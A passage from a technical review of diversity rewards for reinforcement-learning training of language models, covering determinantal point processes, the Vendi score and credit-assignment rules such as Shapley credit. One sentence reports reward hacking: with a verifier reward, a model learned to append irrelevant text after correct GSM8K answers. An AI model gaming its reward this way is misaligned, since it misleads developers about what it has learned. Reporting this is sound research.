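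P(y_1, …, y_K) ∝ π_ref(y_1) × … × π_ref(y_K) × exp([r(y_1) + … + r(y_K) + α log det S] / β),

where π_ref is the reference model and ∝ means "proportional to". If α = β, the exponential cancels the logarithm and leaves det S itself as a factor. The remaining factors belong to single responses, so one can move them into the embeddings. Write φ(y) for the embedding of y and define a rescaled vector

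ψ(y) = √(π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/α)) × φ(y).

The probability of a group is then proportional to the determinant of the matrix of dot products between the ψ vectors. The meaning of a response sets the direction of its vector, and its reward and reference probability set the length. Increasing the reward by about 1.39α doubles the length. A group has a high probability if its vectors span a large volume, which requires long vectors that point in different directions.

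This formula defines a fixed-size determinantal point process, a joint distribution over groups in which one response affects the probability of the others. But a language model that answers the same prompt K times samples each response independently, so the probability of the group is always the product π(y_1) × … × π(y_K).

No product of this kind can match the formula. If a group consists of K copies of the same response y, its determinant is 0, so the formula gives it probability 0, while the policy gives it probability π(y)^K. These agree only if π(y) is 0, and the same argument applies to every response, so all responses would need probability 0, which is impossible. The derivation by Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues uses independent sampling to split the reference probability of a group into factors for each response, but the trained policy also samples independently, so it cannot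 have the distribution they derive.

The problem is worse if the objective uses log det S without adding the identity matrix. Any language model has some chance of giving the same response twice, and a group with a repeated response scores minus infinity. The expected score is therefore minus infinity for every policy, so it can't be used to rank them. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues add the identity matrix to stabilise training, but when responses are sampled independently, it is also needed for the objective to have a meaningful optimum.

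Adding the identity matrix also makes the ideal joint distribution far less repulsive. Suppose K = 2, and Lisbon and Kyoto are unrelated, equally good and equally likely under the reference model. With det S, the ideal group always contains one of each. With det(S + I), a mixed group has a determinant of 4 and a repeated one a determinant of 3. At α = β, the ideal distribution therefore repeats a city in 6/14, or 43%, of groups, which is only slightly below the 50% for a policy that picks each city independently half the time.

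### What independent sampling can reach

What training can reach, at best, is the policy with the highest objective among those that sample independently. With the identity matrix in place, such a policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp([r(y) + α c(y)] / β),

where c(y) is the average leave-one-out credit of response y in a group whose other K − 1 members come from the policy itself. One gets this by setting the derivative of the objective with respect to each probability to zero. The equation is circular, because c depends on π, and it describes a balance. If an answer becomes too common, the other members of its group often repeat it, its credit falls, and its probability goes down again.

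Without the diversity credit, two equally good answers would keep their odds from the reference model. The credit shifts the odds towards the rarer one, but credits for K = 4 differ by at most log 1.6. At α = β, the case Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues analyse, the odds can therefore change by at most a factor of 1.6. If the reference model's odds for Tokyo over an equally good city are 97 to 3, about 32 to 1, they are still at least 20 to 1 under the best policy. At α = 10β the limit is 1.6^10, or about 110, which is enough to make the two cities equally likely. The ratio of α to β therefore matters much more than the picture of a large volume suggests.

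If the KL penalty is negligible and several unrelated answers are equally good, the policy with the highest expected score gives them all the same probability. With four such answers and K = 4, all four responses differ in only 9% of groups, and the average group contains 2.7 distinct answers. The expected scores for groups of four are:

| Equally likely, unrelated answers | Expected log det(S + I) |
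|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 2.06 |
| 4 | 2.38 |
| 10 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.76 |

Two answers already earn 39% of the possible increase, and ten earn 86%. A policy has little to gain from adding an eleventh.

Experimental design, a branch of statistics, describes such a policy better than the determinantal point process does. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues draw this comparison. Suppose a scientist wants to estimate unknown coefficients θ from noisy measurements of z·θ and can choose the vectors z. A D-optimal design is the choice that maximises the determinant of the sum of z zᵀ over all measurements, which makes the region of plausible values for θ as small as possible. A second measurement in nearly the same direction adds little information, as does a second, nearly identical response.

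Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues connect this determinant to the similarity matrix S by writing det(Z Zᵀ) = det(Zᵀ Z), where the columns of Z are the vectors. The equation fails when the number of vectors differs from the number of dimensions. For four embeddings with hundreds of dimensions, the left side is 0, while the right side is det S. Adding an identity matrix inside both determinants makes the equation correct, so the connection holds for the score that DQO uses in training.

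A design can also assign weights to the possible measurements, just as a policy assigns probabilities to responses. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues give a toy example with 90 vectors in three dimensions, of which 40 lie near the first axis, 40 near the second and 10 near the third. Uniform sampling gives the rare third direction a ninth of the total weight. Maximising the log-determinant over the weights balances the three directions, so it does better than uniform sampling if the reward lies along the rare one. The example involves no language model, but a policy can apply such weights by sampling responses independently.

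### Sampling a group jointly

Making answers actually repel each other requires changing how the group is generated. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) notes that a model which generates each text independently does not account for the variety of the set. Its method, PoolDPP, first draws a large pool of candidates and reweights them to correct for how they were sampled. It then uses a fixed-size determinantal point process to choose K of them jointly. The KL divergence between the resulting distribution and the ideal one shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the pool size. On GSM8K, PoolDPP raised diversity and changed pass@K by no more than 0.01. It needs no further training, but the model has to generate many more responses than it returns.

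Another option is to show the model its earlier answers. *Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization* (Kazimi, Dunlop and Yanardag, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter language model to write varied prompts for a video generator. The reward combines relevance with the increase in log det(S + I) when the new prompt joins a reference set of varied prompts. After training, the model writes K prompts one at a time, with the earlier ones in view, so it can avoid repeating itself, which DQO's policy can't do. However, the reference set consists of curated examples during training and the model's own prompts afterwards, which may be less varied.

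### The city experiment

The city recommendation task provides the most direct comparison of the determinant with mean pairwise distance. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues trained one model with GRPO on the reward alone, one with DQO, and one with a version of DQO that replaces the log-determinant with mean pairwise distance.

| Training | Cities recommended, with counts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
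| DQO with pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| DQO with determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven other cities once each |

Both diversity rewards stopped the model from defaulting to Tokyo. With pairwise distance, two cities accounted for 85 of the 100 recommendations, which Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues interpret as an example of the clustering problem. With the determinant, the model recommended eleven different cities instead of four.

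The difference between the two scores is smaller than those totals suggest. Three cities account for 86 of the determinant model's recommendations, and seven of its eleven cities appear only once. The chance that two random recommendations name different cities is 6% for the GRPO model, 62% with pairwise distance and 71% with the determinant. One would also expect a concentration on a few answers with groups of about four, because each further answer adds little to the score.

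It is also unclear whether clustering explains the pairwise result. The theory predicts two groups of answers far apart in meaning, but New Orleans and Asheville are both cities in the American South. Answers recommending them may still have distant embeddings, since each comes with a reason, but the counts don't measure that distance. With one trained model per method, chance could also account for some of the difference.

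### Results on instructions and mathematics

The larger experiments cover following instructions (the Dolly dataset), mathematics (GSM8K), news summaries and short stories. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K and Llama-3.2-1B on the other tasks. They compared DQO with training on the reward alone, using GRPO for mathematics and PPO for the other tasks. On Dolly and GSM8K they also compared it with two other diversity methods. GRPO-entropy is the method of Yao and colleagues, and GRPO-likelihood gives extra weight to answers with a low probability under the policy.

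In the table, distinct-4 is the share of four-word sequences that are unique across ten responses. The next column is 1 minus self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording. In both columns, higher numbers mean more variety. For GSM8K, pass@1 and pass@10 are percentages of problems solved. For Dolly, they are the reward model's score for one response and its best score among ten.

| Task | Method | Distinct-4 | 1 − self-BLEU | pass@1 | pass@10 |
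|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | PPO | 0.64 | 0.41 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| Dolly | GRPO-likelihood | 0.70 | 0.46 | 5.86 | 8.50 |
| Dolly | GRPO-entropy | 0.75 | 0.56 | 4.71 | 7.70 |
| Dolly | DQO | 0.69 | 0.46 | 5.92 | 8.74 |
| GSM8K | GRPO | 0.32 | 0.09 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| GSM8K | GRPO-entropy | 0.38 | 0.12 | 77.0 | 92.6 |
| GSM8K | DQO | 0.42 | 0.14 | 76.3 | 91.2 |

Compared with training on the reward alone, DQO produced more varied wording on both tasks. On GSM8K it raised pass@10 by 3.3 points and lowered pass@1 by half a point. This is the pattern to hope for, since varied attempts help when only one of ten has to be correct.

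The comparison with other diversity methods is much closer. On GSM8K, GRPO-entropy solved more problems than DQO with one attempt and with ten, although its wording varied less. On Dolly, GRPO-likelihood matched DQO's diversity almost exactly and came within 0.06 of its pass@1. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues argue that DQO is more consistent, because it did well on both datasets, while the entropy method lost quality on Dolly and the likelihood method did poorly on GSM8K. But they took the settings of the two competing methods from the original papers. The entropy method was developed for mathematical reasoning, and a different weight might have suited Dolly better.

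The quality gain on Dolly is also uncertain. DQO's pass@1 is 5.92 in the main comparison, but the same configuration scores 6.56 in the tests of different kernels and ridges. The difference of 0.64 is more than twice DQO's lead of 0.27 over PPO. The same reward model supplied the training reward and scores the Dolly responses, so a higher score may not mean that people would prefer the answers.

Final answers on GSM8K can be checked automatically, but the DQO runs on it also used a reward model, because with a verifier reward the model learned to add irrelevant text after a correct answer. The runs therefore don't show how DQO performs with verifier rewards, the most common setup for training reasoning models.

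A simpler way to get varied answers is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more probable. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues sampled the trained models at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. The model trained with DQO gave a better combination of the two than the model trained on the reward alone, so its advantage doesn't come only from more random word choices.

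## The Vendi score and the effective number of distinct answers

The log-determinant score ranks group B above group A, but its values of 2.63 and 2.20 are hard to interpret on their own. The Vendi score converts the same eigenvalues into an effective number of unrelated answers, which is 2.00 for group A and 3.46 for group B.

### From species to eigenvalues

In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2023) borrowed this kind of count from ecology. A forest with 97 oaks and 3 birches is hardly more varied than one with 100 oaks, so ecologists account for how common each species is. They take the share p_i of each species, calculate the entropy −(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + …), and raise e to that power. Four equally common species give 4, while 97 oaks and 3 birches give 1.14.

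The same arithmetic applies to the city experiment by Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, if each city counts as a separate species. Their GRPO model recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York 3 times, which gives an effective number of 1.14 cities. The effective number was 3.03 for the version trained on pairwise distance and 4.56 for the version trained on the determinant.

Responses don't usually come sorted into species. Two recommendations of Lisbon may give different reasons, and one of them may have a lot in common with a recommendation of Porto. Friedman and Dieng therefore replace the species shares with the eigenvalues of S/K, which are the eigenvalues λ_i of S divided by the group size. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they can play the part of shares:

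Vendi score = exp(−sum of μ_i log μ_i), where μ_i = λ_i/K.

Eigenvalues of zero contribute nothing. If every pair of responses in a group is either identical or unrelated, the nonzero eigenvalues of S are the numbers of copies of each answer, and the formula reduces to the ecological one. Group A has shares of 1/2 and 1/2, which give a score of 2.00. Group B has one share of 1/2 and three of 1/6. Its entropy is ½ log 2 + ½ log 6 = ½ log 12, so its score is √12, or 3.46.

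The name "Vendi" is short for "von Neumann diversity". The von Neumann entropy is the entropy of the eigenvalues of a density matrix, which describes the state of a system in quantum mechanics. Like S/K, a density matrix is positive semidefinite and its diagonal adds up to 1.

The score is 1 when all K responses are identical and K when they are all unrelated. Scores in between depend on the encoder and the similarity function, as *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) points out, so a score of 3.46 from one encoder isn't comparable with 3.46 from another.

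### Variety in several respects at once

Friedman and Dieng's main criticism of average distance is that it does not capture correlations between the ways in which items differ. They illustrate this with coloured shapes, but it also applies to travel advice. Suppose each response recommends Lisbon or Kyoto, in a practical or a poetic tone. Two responses have similarity 1 if they share both city and tone, 1/2 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither.

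One group contains two practical answers about Lisbon and two poetic answers about Kyoto. Another contains all four combinations of city and tone. Both have a mean pairwise distance of 0.667. The kernel matrix has eigenvalues 2, 2, 0, 0 for the first group and 2, 1, 1, 0 for the second, so the Vendi score is 2.00 for the first and 2.83 for the second. In the first group, the city determines the tone, so tone adds no further diversity. The log-determinant score is also higher for the second group, at 2.48 compared with 2.20.

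Friedman and Dieng also prove that when a group splits into parts with nothing in common, the logarithm of its score is the entropy of the parts' relative sizes plus the average of the parts' log scores, weighted by size. For example, suppose four of eight responses are identical and the other four are unrelated to them and to each other. The halves score 1 and 4, so the whole group scores 2 × √(1 × 4) = 4. The score is lower than the number of distinct answers, which is five, because one answer takes up half the group.

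The Vendi score shares a weakness with the determinant in that it favours the extremes on the quarter circle of travel recommendations. With the dot product as the kernel, two identical responses at each end score 2.00, while four evenly spaced responses score 1.82.

### The order of the score

Shannon's entropy, used above, belongs to a family that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) gives the formula for matrices in a study of a language model's internal representations. Its exponential is a Vendi score of order q:

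(sum of μ_i^q)^(1/(1 − q)).

The ordinary Vendi score is the limit as the order q approaches 1. Higher orders give more weight to the largest eigenvalues. At order 0, the score is the number of eigenvalues above zero, and at infinite order it is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue's share of the total.

| Group of four | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: two unrelated answers, twice each | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
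| Three copies and one unrelated answer | 2 | 1.75 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Group B: four answers, all similarities 1/3 | 4 | 3.46 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Four answers, all similarities 0.9 | 4 | 1.42 | 1.17 | 1.08 |

Order 0 would make a poor reward because it counts four paraphrases with similarities of 0.9 as four fully distinct answers. Infinite order again gives groups A and B the same score. Orders 1 and 2 avoid both problems, though order 1 gives the paraphrases more than twice as much credit above the minimum score of 1 as order 2 does.

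Order 2 doesn't require any eigenvalues. The squares of the eigenvalues of S add up to the same total as the squares of all its entries, so

order-2 score = K² / (sum of S_ij² over all i and j).

In group A, eight of the sixteen entries are 1 and the others are 0, which gives 16/8 = 2. In group B, the squares of the entries add up to 4 + 12/9 = 5.33, which gives 16/5.33 = 3.

This makes order 2 a pairwise score, since it depends only on the average squared similarity. It still distinguishes group A from group B because squaring penalises a few very similar pairs more than many moderately similar ones. Group A's two pairs of copies contribute 2 to the sum of squared similarities, while group B's six pairs contribute only 6/9. Part of the clustering problem with mean pairwise distance therefore comes from averaging unsquared similarities, and averaging their squares reduces the problem without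 a determinant.

Skipping the eigenvalue computation saves little when scoring a group of responses. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) puts the ordinary score at roughly K²d + K³ operations for K responses with embeddings of length d. With eight responses and 384 dimensions, both steps are very small. Building the similarity matrix (K²d) takes about 25,000 operations, and computing the eigenvalues (K³) takes about 512.

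### Balance and the effect of a duplicate

If a policy gives Lisbon twice and Kyoto once, the Vendi score is 1.89. Adding a third Lisbon lowers it to 1.75, although the group still contains both cities. Adding a second Kyoto instead raises it to 2.00. The score measures how evenly the responses cover the answers, so a duplicate can raise or lower it.

When the distinct answers are unrelated, giving one of them slightly more weight raises the score if its share is below 1 divided by the current score, and lowers it if its share is above that. With two Lisbons and one Kyoto, the threshold is 1/1.89 = 0.53, so slightly more weight on Kyoto (share 0.33) raises the score and slightly more on Lisbon (share 0.67) lowers it. Adding a new answer unrelated to all K existing ones always raises the score, by a factor of at least (K + 1)/K.

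Adding a copy of a response can lower the Vendi score. In the group with three Lisbons and a Kyoto, the leave-one-out credit under this score is −0.14 for each Lisbon and 0.75 for Kyoto. The log-determinant score with a ridge of 1 never falls when a response joins the group, and an extra copy raises it slightly.

Despite this difference, both formulas give their highest score to K unrelated answers when every group has K responses. The difference matters when the number of scored responses varies. Suppose a training method applies the diversity score only to correct responses, and three of a group's four responses are correct: two copies of one proof and one different proof. If the fourth response becomes correct by repeating the common proof, the Vendi score falls from 1.89 to 1.75, so the policy loses some diversity reward for solving the problem once more. The log-determinant score would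 rise, which avoids that penalty, but the diversity bonus would then partly reward correctness, which the verifier already rewards.

The Vendi score can also favor the more balanced of two groups of equal size. For example, one group of ten responses might contain two unrelated answers five times each, while another contains one answer eight times and two others once each. The log-determinant score is log 36 for both groups. The Vendi score is 2.00 for the even split and 1.89 for the uneven one, and the gap is wider at order 2, where the scores are 2.00 and 1.52.

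The incentive to find more answers depends largely on whether the reward is the Vendi score or its logarithm. The table covers groups of four responses from policies that choose equally often among a number of unrelated answers. It shows each policy's average gain in reward over four identical responses, as a share of the gain from four unrelated responses.

| Equally likely answers | Mean pairwise distance | Log-determinant score | Log of Vendi score | Vendi score |
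|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 39% | 39% | 25% |
| 4 | 75% | 66% | 66% | 53% |
| 10 | 90% | 86% | 86% | 79% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

In this setting, the log-determinant score and the logarithm of the Vendi score are practically interchangeable. The Vendi score itself leaves more of the reward to be gained after the second and fourth distinct answers, which suits open-ended tasks. But it gives a smaller share of the reward for the first step away from collapse, which matters most for a badly narrowed model.

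The logarithm also has a theoretical advantage. One can calculate the Vendi score for a whole distribution by weighting each response by its probability. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) proves that the logarithm of this score is a concave function of the weights, so an equal mix of two policies has a log score at least as high as the average of theirs. Maximising the log score over the probabilities therefore can't get stuck at a local peak below the global maximum. This guarantee may not carry over to training, because a group of K samples only approximates the full distribution and a model's parameters don't control each probability independently.

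### Matrix spectral functions

In *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026) relate the log-determinant and Vendi scores through matrix spectral functions, which apply the same function φ to every eigenvalue of a matrix and add up the results. Choosing φ(x) = log(1 + x) gives the log-determinant score, and φ(x) = −x log x gives the entropy used to compute the Vendi score.

The family is useful because a theorem gives a condition under which its scores are submodular, or have diminishing returns. A score is submodular if adding an item to a set always gains at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the first. The theorem requires −φ′, the negative of φ's slope, to be "matrix monotone", which means that it preserves the ordering of matrices as well as numbers. It isn't enough for φ to flatten out as x grows, because a new item changes the eigenvectors as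 well as the eigenvalues. The function log(1 + x) meets the condition, but x/(1 + x) doesn't, although its graph has a similar shape.

For the log-determinant score, submodularity means that a response's credit never grows as more responses join the group. Bilmes and colleagues conclude that the logarithm of the Vendi score is submodular too, but the formula in their theorem uses the eigenvalues of S without dividing by K. With the division, the result no longer holds. Adding a Kyoto to a group of one Lisbon and one Kyoto lowers the log score by 0.057, while adding it to two Lisbons and one Kyoto raises the score by 0.057. The same response earns more credit in the larger group, which violates submodularity.

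The version without the division equals K × (log Vendi score − log K). For a fixed K, it ranks groups in the same order as the Vendi score. The two behave quite differently when K varies, because this version is 0 both for a single response and for any number of unrelated ones. A proof about one version therefore doesn't carry over to the other when credits are computed by comparing groups of K and K − 1 responses.

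The experiments by Bilmes and colleagues are more relevant to using the score as a target. They selected subsets of ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and trained a small image classifier on each subset with the same amount of computation. An earlier study had found that training sets with higher Vendi scores led to better test accuracy, but it had built those sets by indirect methods such as clustering. Bilmes and colleagues could maximise the score directly because they found a way to update the eigenvalues after adding each image, which made the search about 35,000 times faster on average.

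Accuracy rose with the Vendi score over moderate scores, as before, but fell among the sets with the highest scores. A competing measure called facility location, which scores a subset by how well its members represent the rest of the data, predicted accuracy much better from the same embeddings. Random subsets had almost identical scores and accuracies, so they alone would not have revealed the reversal.

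Reinforcement learning also maximises its reward directly, so a strong correlation between Vendi score and usefulness among ordinary model outputs is weak evidence that the score would make a good reward. The analogy is limited because a group of eight responses leaves much less room for extreme scores than a set of 120,000 images, and because training normally combines the diversity score with a reward for quality.

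### Skills and music trained on the score

*VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) uses the Vendi score as a reward for an agent that learns several skills without an outside task. Each skill is a way of moving, and a goal label determines which one the agent follows. The similarity matrix compares whole skills, so it has one row and one column per skill.

The agent keeps the most recent path of every skill in memory. In each episode it picks one skill at random and follows it for a fixed number of steps. After each step, it replaces one point of that skill's old path with the new position, updates the skill's similarities to every other skill, and recalculates the Vendi score. The full score is the reward for that step. Lintunen also defines variants, including one that uses the change in the score over time.

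This needs no separate credit rule because only one skill moves during an episode. The stored paths of the others stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the active skill. In GRPO, by contrast, all the responses in a group arrive together.

Lintunen tested the method in a small two-dimensional world with eight skills and three similarity functions. When the function compared the directions of the skills' average positions, the skills spread out at different angles. A second function, based on the distance between the sets of visited positions, pushed the skills apart. With the third, which compared how much area the paths covered, the agent learned some compact movements and some sprawling ones. A run with 16 skills combined direction and area. These results show that the choice of similarity function determines the kind of variety an agent learns. They are a proof of concept,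 however, and don't establish that the skills help with later tasks.

To speed up training, Lintunen ran many copies of the world in parallel, which complicated the reward. With one shared memory, steps by the same skill in different copies would receive the same score, even if they had little in common. With separate memories, a skill could become more distinctive in one copy and more like its neighbours in another. Lintunen chose separate memories and refilled all of them from the current skills between rounds of training.

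*DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) included the Vendi score among 20 rewards for a diffusion model that generates music from text. Such a model turns random noise into audio through repeated small corrections. Before each update, the model generates two batches of music. The batch with the higher score becomes the positive set and the other becomes the negative set. The algorithm then goes through the batches pair by pair and swaps two pieces whenever this raises the positive set's score. The update makes the positive pieces more likely and the negative ones less likely.

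Swapping keeps the batches the same size, so the Vendi score's uneven treatment of duplicates across group sizes has no effect. Models trained this way beat the baseline on their target reward 81.45% of the time, averaged over all 20 rewards. This average is stronger evidence for the general method than for the Vendi reward in particular.

### Mostly a measuring tool for language models

No published work appears to have trained a language model with the Vendi score as its reward. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* presents a method that works with any group score that doesn't depend on the order of the responses, including the Vendi score, but develops it with pairwise distance and the log-determinant. Language-model papers from 2026 mostly use the Vendi score for evaluation.

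*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), for example, trains an 8-billion-parameter model to answer differently depending on a numbered role in its instructions. Each response above a quality threshold receives a diversity reward equal to its distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. The trained model scores 4.4 on a measure based on the Vendi score, compared with 2.86 for DivPO, an earlier method that trains on preferences for varied, high-quality responses. Since the reward uses a different formula, the model can't have reached the higher score just by exploiting the details of the Vendi calculation, although the reward and the measure both depend on embeddings.

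*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) applies the score to the questions that one model writes to train another, and tracks it across training rounds. Each calculation uses up to 5,000 questions, so the effective number can be far higher than in a GRPO group, where it can't exceed K.

RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, used the Vendi score to measure the diversity of training data instead of outputs. They prompted a 3-billion-parameter model to solve each grade-school problem in several ways, such as working backwards or splitting it into smaller problems. They kept the correct solutions and trained the model on them before reinforcement learning. This data had a Vendi score of 13.81, compared with 10.95 for solutions from a stronger model, and it led to better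 results with one attempt and with 64. The two datasets also differ in which model wrote the solutions, so the comparison doesn't show that diversity caused the improvement. In separate runs that varied the number of solution methods per problem, the best number differed between benchmarks.

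## Dividing a group's score among its members

Mean pairwise distance, the log-determinant and the Vendi score each give one number for a whole group, but GRPO needs a separate reward for every response. Giving every response the group's full score has no effect under GRPO.

### Why a shared bonus cancels

If every response in a group receives the same bonus, the group's mean reward rises by that amount, so the bonus cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. For example, if one of four responses is correct, its advantage is 1.73 whether the bonus is 0.1 or 10.

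GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, so a diversity score shared by the whole group cancels out. Without that subtraction, a shared score would work, though noisily, because responses that tend to appear in varied groups would receive high scores more often and become more likely over many groups.

Researchers have worked around this by giving members of a group different credit, comparing several groups for the same prompt, or scoring many overlapping subsets of one group.

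### Leave-one-out credit

Leave-one-out credit, the drop in the group's score when one response is removed, has a simple formula for mean pairwise distance. Let D be the group's mean pairwise distance and q the mean distance from one response to the other K − 1. All the distances in the group add up to K(K − 1)D/2, and those that involve this response add up to (K − 1)q. Removing it leaves (K − 1)(K − 2)/2 pairs, with a mean distance of

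(KD − 2q) / (K − 2).

Subtracting this from D gives

credit = 2(q − D) / (K − 2).

A response earns positive credit if its mean distance to the others, q, is greater than the group's mean pairwise distance, D. The average of q over the group is D, so the credits add up to zero. Computing them requires at least three responses, because removing one from a group of two leaves a single response, which has no pairwise distance.

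*Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* derives the same relation and uses it as a shortcut. For a given group, the credit is q shifted by one constant and multiplied by another. GRPO's standardisation removes both constants, so a training method can use q directly without scoring the smaller groups.

The choice of score affects the credits considerably. The table gives the credits for a group of three identical responses recommending Lisbon and one unrelated response recommending Kyoto. The last column is the Kyoto response's credit minus that of one Lisbon response. One row uses Shapley credit, an alternative to leave-one-out credit that averages what a response adds to the score over all orders in which the group could form.

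| Score and credit rule | Each Lisbon | Kyoto | Sum of credits | Kyoto's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance, leave-one-out | −0.17 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Log-determinant with identity, leave-one-out | 0.29 | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.41 |
| Log-determinant with identity, Shapley | 0.46 | 0.69 | 2.08 | 0.23 |
| Vendi score, leave-one-out | −0.14 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.89 |

In this group, D is 0.5 because three of the six pairs are at distance 1. Each Lisbon response has q = 1/3, which gives a credit of 2(1/3 − 1/2)/2 = −0.17. The Kyoto response has q = 1, which gives a credit of 0.50.

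GRPO subtracts the group mean, so only the differences between credits matter, and the Lisbons' negative credits are not penalties in themselves. If a method also standardises the credits before adding them to the advantages, all four rows become identical, with −0.58 for each Lisbon and 1.73 for Kyoto. The rules then differ only in groups where the credits take more than two values. If a method instead adds the credits to the rewards at a fixed weight, the gap between Kyoto's credit and the Lisbons' determines how strongly training favours Kyoto.

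### Credits for agents

*Explicit Trajectory Diversity* tested standardised credits on agents, which complete a task through a series of actions. Its method, TJPO, describes each attempt with a short list of statistics, such as the share of moves that went to each location, instead of an embedding. It standardises the credits within each group of eight attempts, multiplies them by 0.3 and adds them to the advantages of an existing GRPO-style method.

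The main test used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and a 7-billion-parameter model. With pairwise credits based on location, the mean distance between successful attempts rose from 0.086 to 0.132, while the success rate fell from 91.6% to 90.5%. With credits based on types of action, the corresponding distance rose from 0.050 to 0.078, but the success rate fell to 86.8%.

Another test measured whether the variety helped when one way of completing a task was blocked. In each of 15 tasks, an agent could normally use objects from either of two kinds of location, but the test made one kind unavailable. A model trained with a credit weight of 0.5 succeeded in 85.4% of attempts, compared with 77.9% for a model trained without diversity credits. This is better evidence of a benefit than a higher diversity score, since the training reward didn't include the disruption. But each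 result comes from a single training run, and the tasks were chosen because they have alternative solutions.

TJPO also has a determinant version, in which a response's credit is the determinant for the full group divided by the determinant without that response. This ratio is the exponential of the leave-one-out log-determinant credit and is easier to handle when the ridge is small. With a ridge of 0.0001 instead of 1, the log-determinant credit would be −8.8 for each Lisbon response and about 0 for Kyoto, while the ratios would be about 0.00015 and 1.

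The determinant runs may have trained mostly on pairwise credits. When a group's determinant is 10⁻¹⁰ or less, the method replaces the ratio with an average of pairwise differences. The highest average determinant score in the ALFWorld evaluation corresponds to a determinant of about 10⁻¹⁷ for a group with eight successful attempts. Many training groups probably fell below the threshold too, so these runs can't show whether determinant credits work better than pairwise ones.

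### How copies hide one another's value

Leave-one-out credit can give a useful answer no credit if the group contains it several times. Suppose the score counts distinct cities. Removing one of the three Lisbons leaves two distinct cities, so each Lisbon gets a credit of 0. But removing all three would halve the score. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* calls this problem mutual masking.

The log-determinant score has a milder form of this problem. If a group contains M copies of an answer that is unrelated to everything else, each copy gets leave-one-out credit of log(1 + 1/M), which is 0.69 for a single copy, 0.29 for three and 0.13 for seven.

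Shapley credit, which comes from game theory, addresses this by adding the responses one at a time and measuring how much each one raises the score. A response's credit is its average increase over all possible orders. The first Lisbon added raises the score by log 2 = 0.69, the second by log(3/2) = 0.41 and the third by log(4/3) = 0.29. Each Lisbon is first, second and third equally often, so each gets the average, 0.46. Kyoto raises the score by 0.69 wherever it comes in the order, so its credit is 0.69.

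Leave-one-out credit measures only what a response adds when it joins the group last. The log-determinant score has diminishing returns, so a response's Shapley credit is always at least as high as its leave-one-out credit. Shapley credits also add up to the score of the whole group, which here is log 8 = 2.08.

Masking occurs only when the score has diminishing returns. If the score is the sum of all pairwise distances, leave-one-out gives each response its total distance to the others and Shapley gives it half of that, so the two rules give identical values after standardisation.

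For a diversity bonus, a low credit for copies isn't necessarily a mistake. Leave-one-out credit has the same average gradient as the group's full score, so it correctly reflects how little the score would gain if the policy produced more copies. Shapley credit follows a different objective. A response is equally likely to arrive in any position, and the score before its arrival doesn't affect the average gradient. If V_n is the expected score of n responses from the policy, Shapley credit therefore follows the gradient of

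V_1 + V_2/2 + V_3/3 + … + V_K/K.

This rewards variety in groups of every size up to K, with the most weight on small ones. It also gives Kyoto a smaller lead, 0.23 compared with 0.41, so it favors the rare answer less at the same weight.

### GCPO's credit rule

Masking does more harm when the credits also determine how much more a correct answer earns than a wrong one, as they do in GCPO (Group Cooperative Policy Optimization), the method that *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* introduces. GCPO gives wrong responses nothing and divides the group's total verifier reward among the correct ones in proportion to their Shapley credits.

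It calculates the credits from a team value, which for any subset A of the correct responses is

v(A) = log det(I + η S_A),

where S_A is the similarity matrix of the subset. The experiments use η = 1, which makes v the same log-determinant score as in DQO. The marginal contribution of response i to A is v(A with i) − v(A), and for a correct response with embedding z it equals

log(1 + η zᵀ M⁻¹ z), where M = I + η × (sum of z_j z_jᵀ over the members of A).

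The term zᵀ M⁻¹ z measures how much of the response's direction the subset A leaves uncovered. It is 1 if the response is unrelated to every member of A. With η = 1, it falls to 1/2 if A contains one copy of the response and to 1/4 if A contains three copies.

The Shapley credit is a weighted average of these contributions over all subsets that don't contain i. If the group has m correct responses, a subset with s members has the weight

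s! (m − s − 1)! / m!,

which is the probability that exactly those members arrive before i in a random order. For M identical correct responses, *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* derives a credit of log(1 + ηM)/M each. This formula applies if any other correct responses are unrelated to the copies.

The choice of credit rule matters, for example, in a group of eight responses where three are copies of one correct solution, a fourth is an unrelated correct solution, and the other four are wrong. The table compares the GRPO advantages under ordinary rewards with those after dividing the same total reward according to each credit rule.

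| Rule | Each correct copy | Unrelated correct solution | Each wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verifier reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
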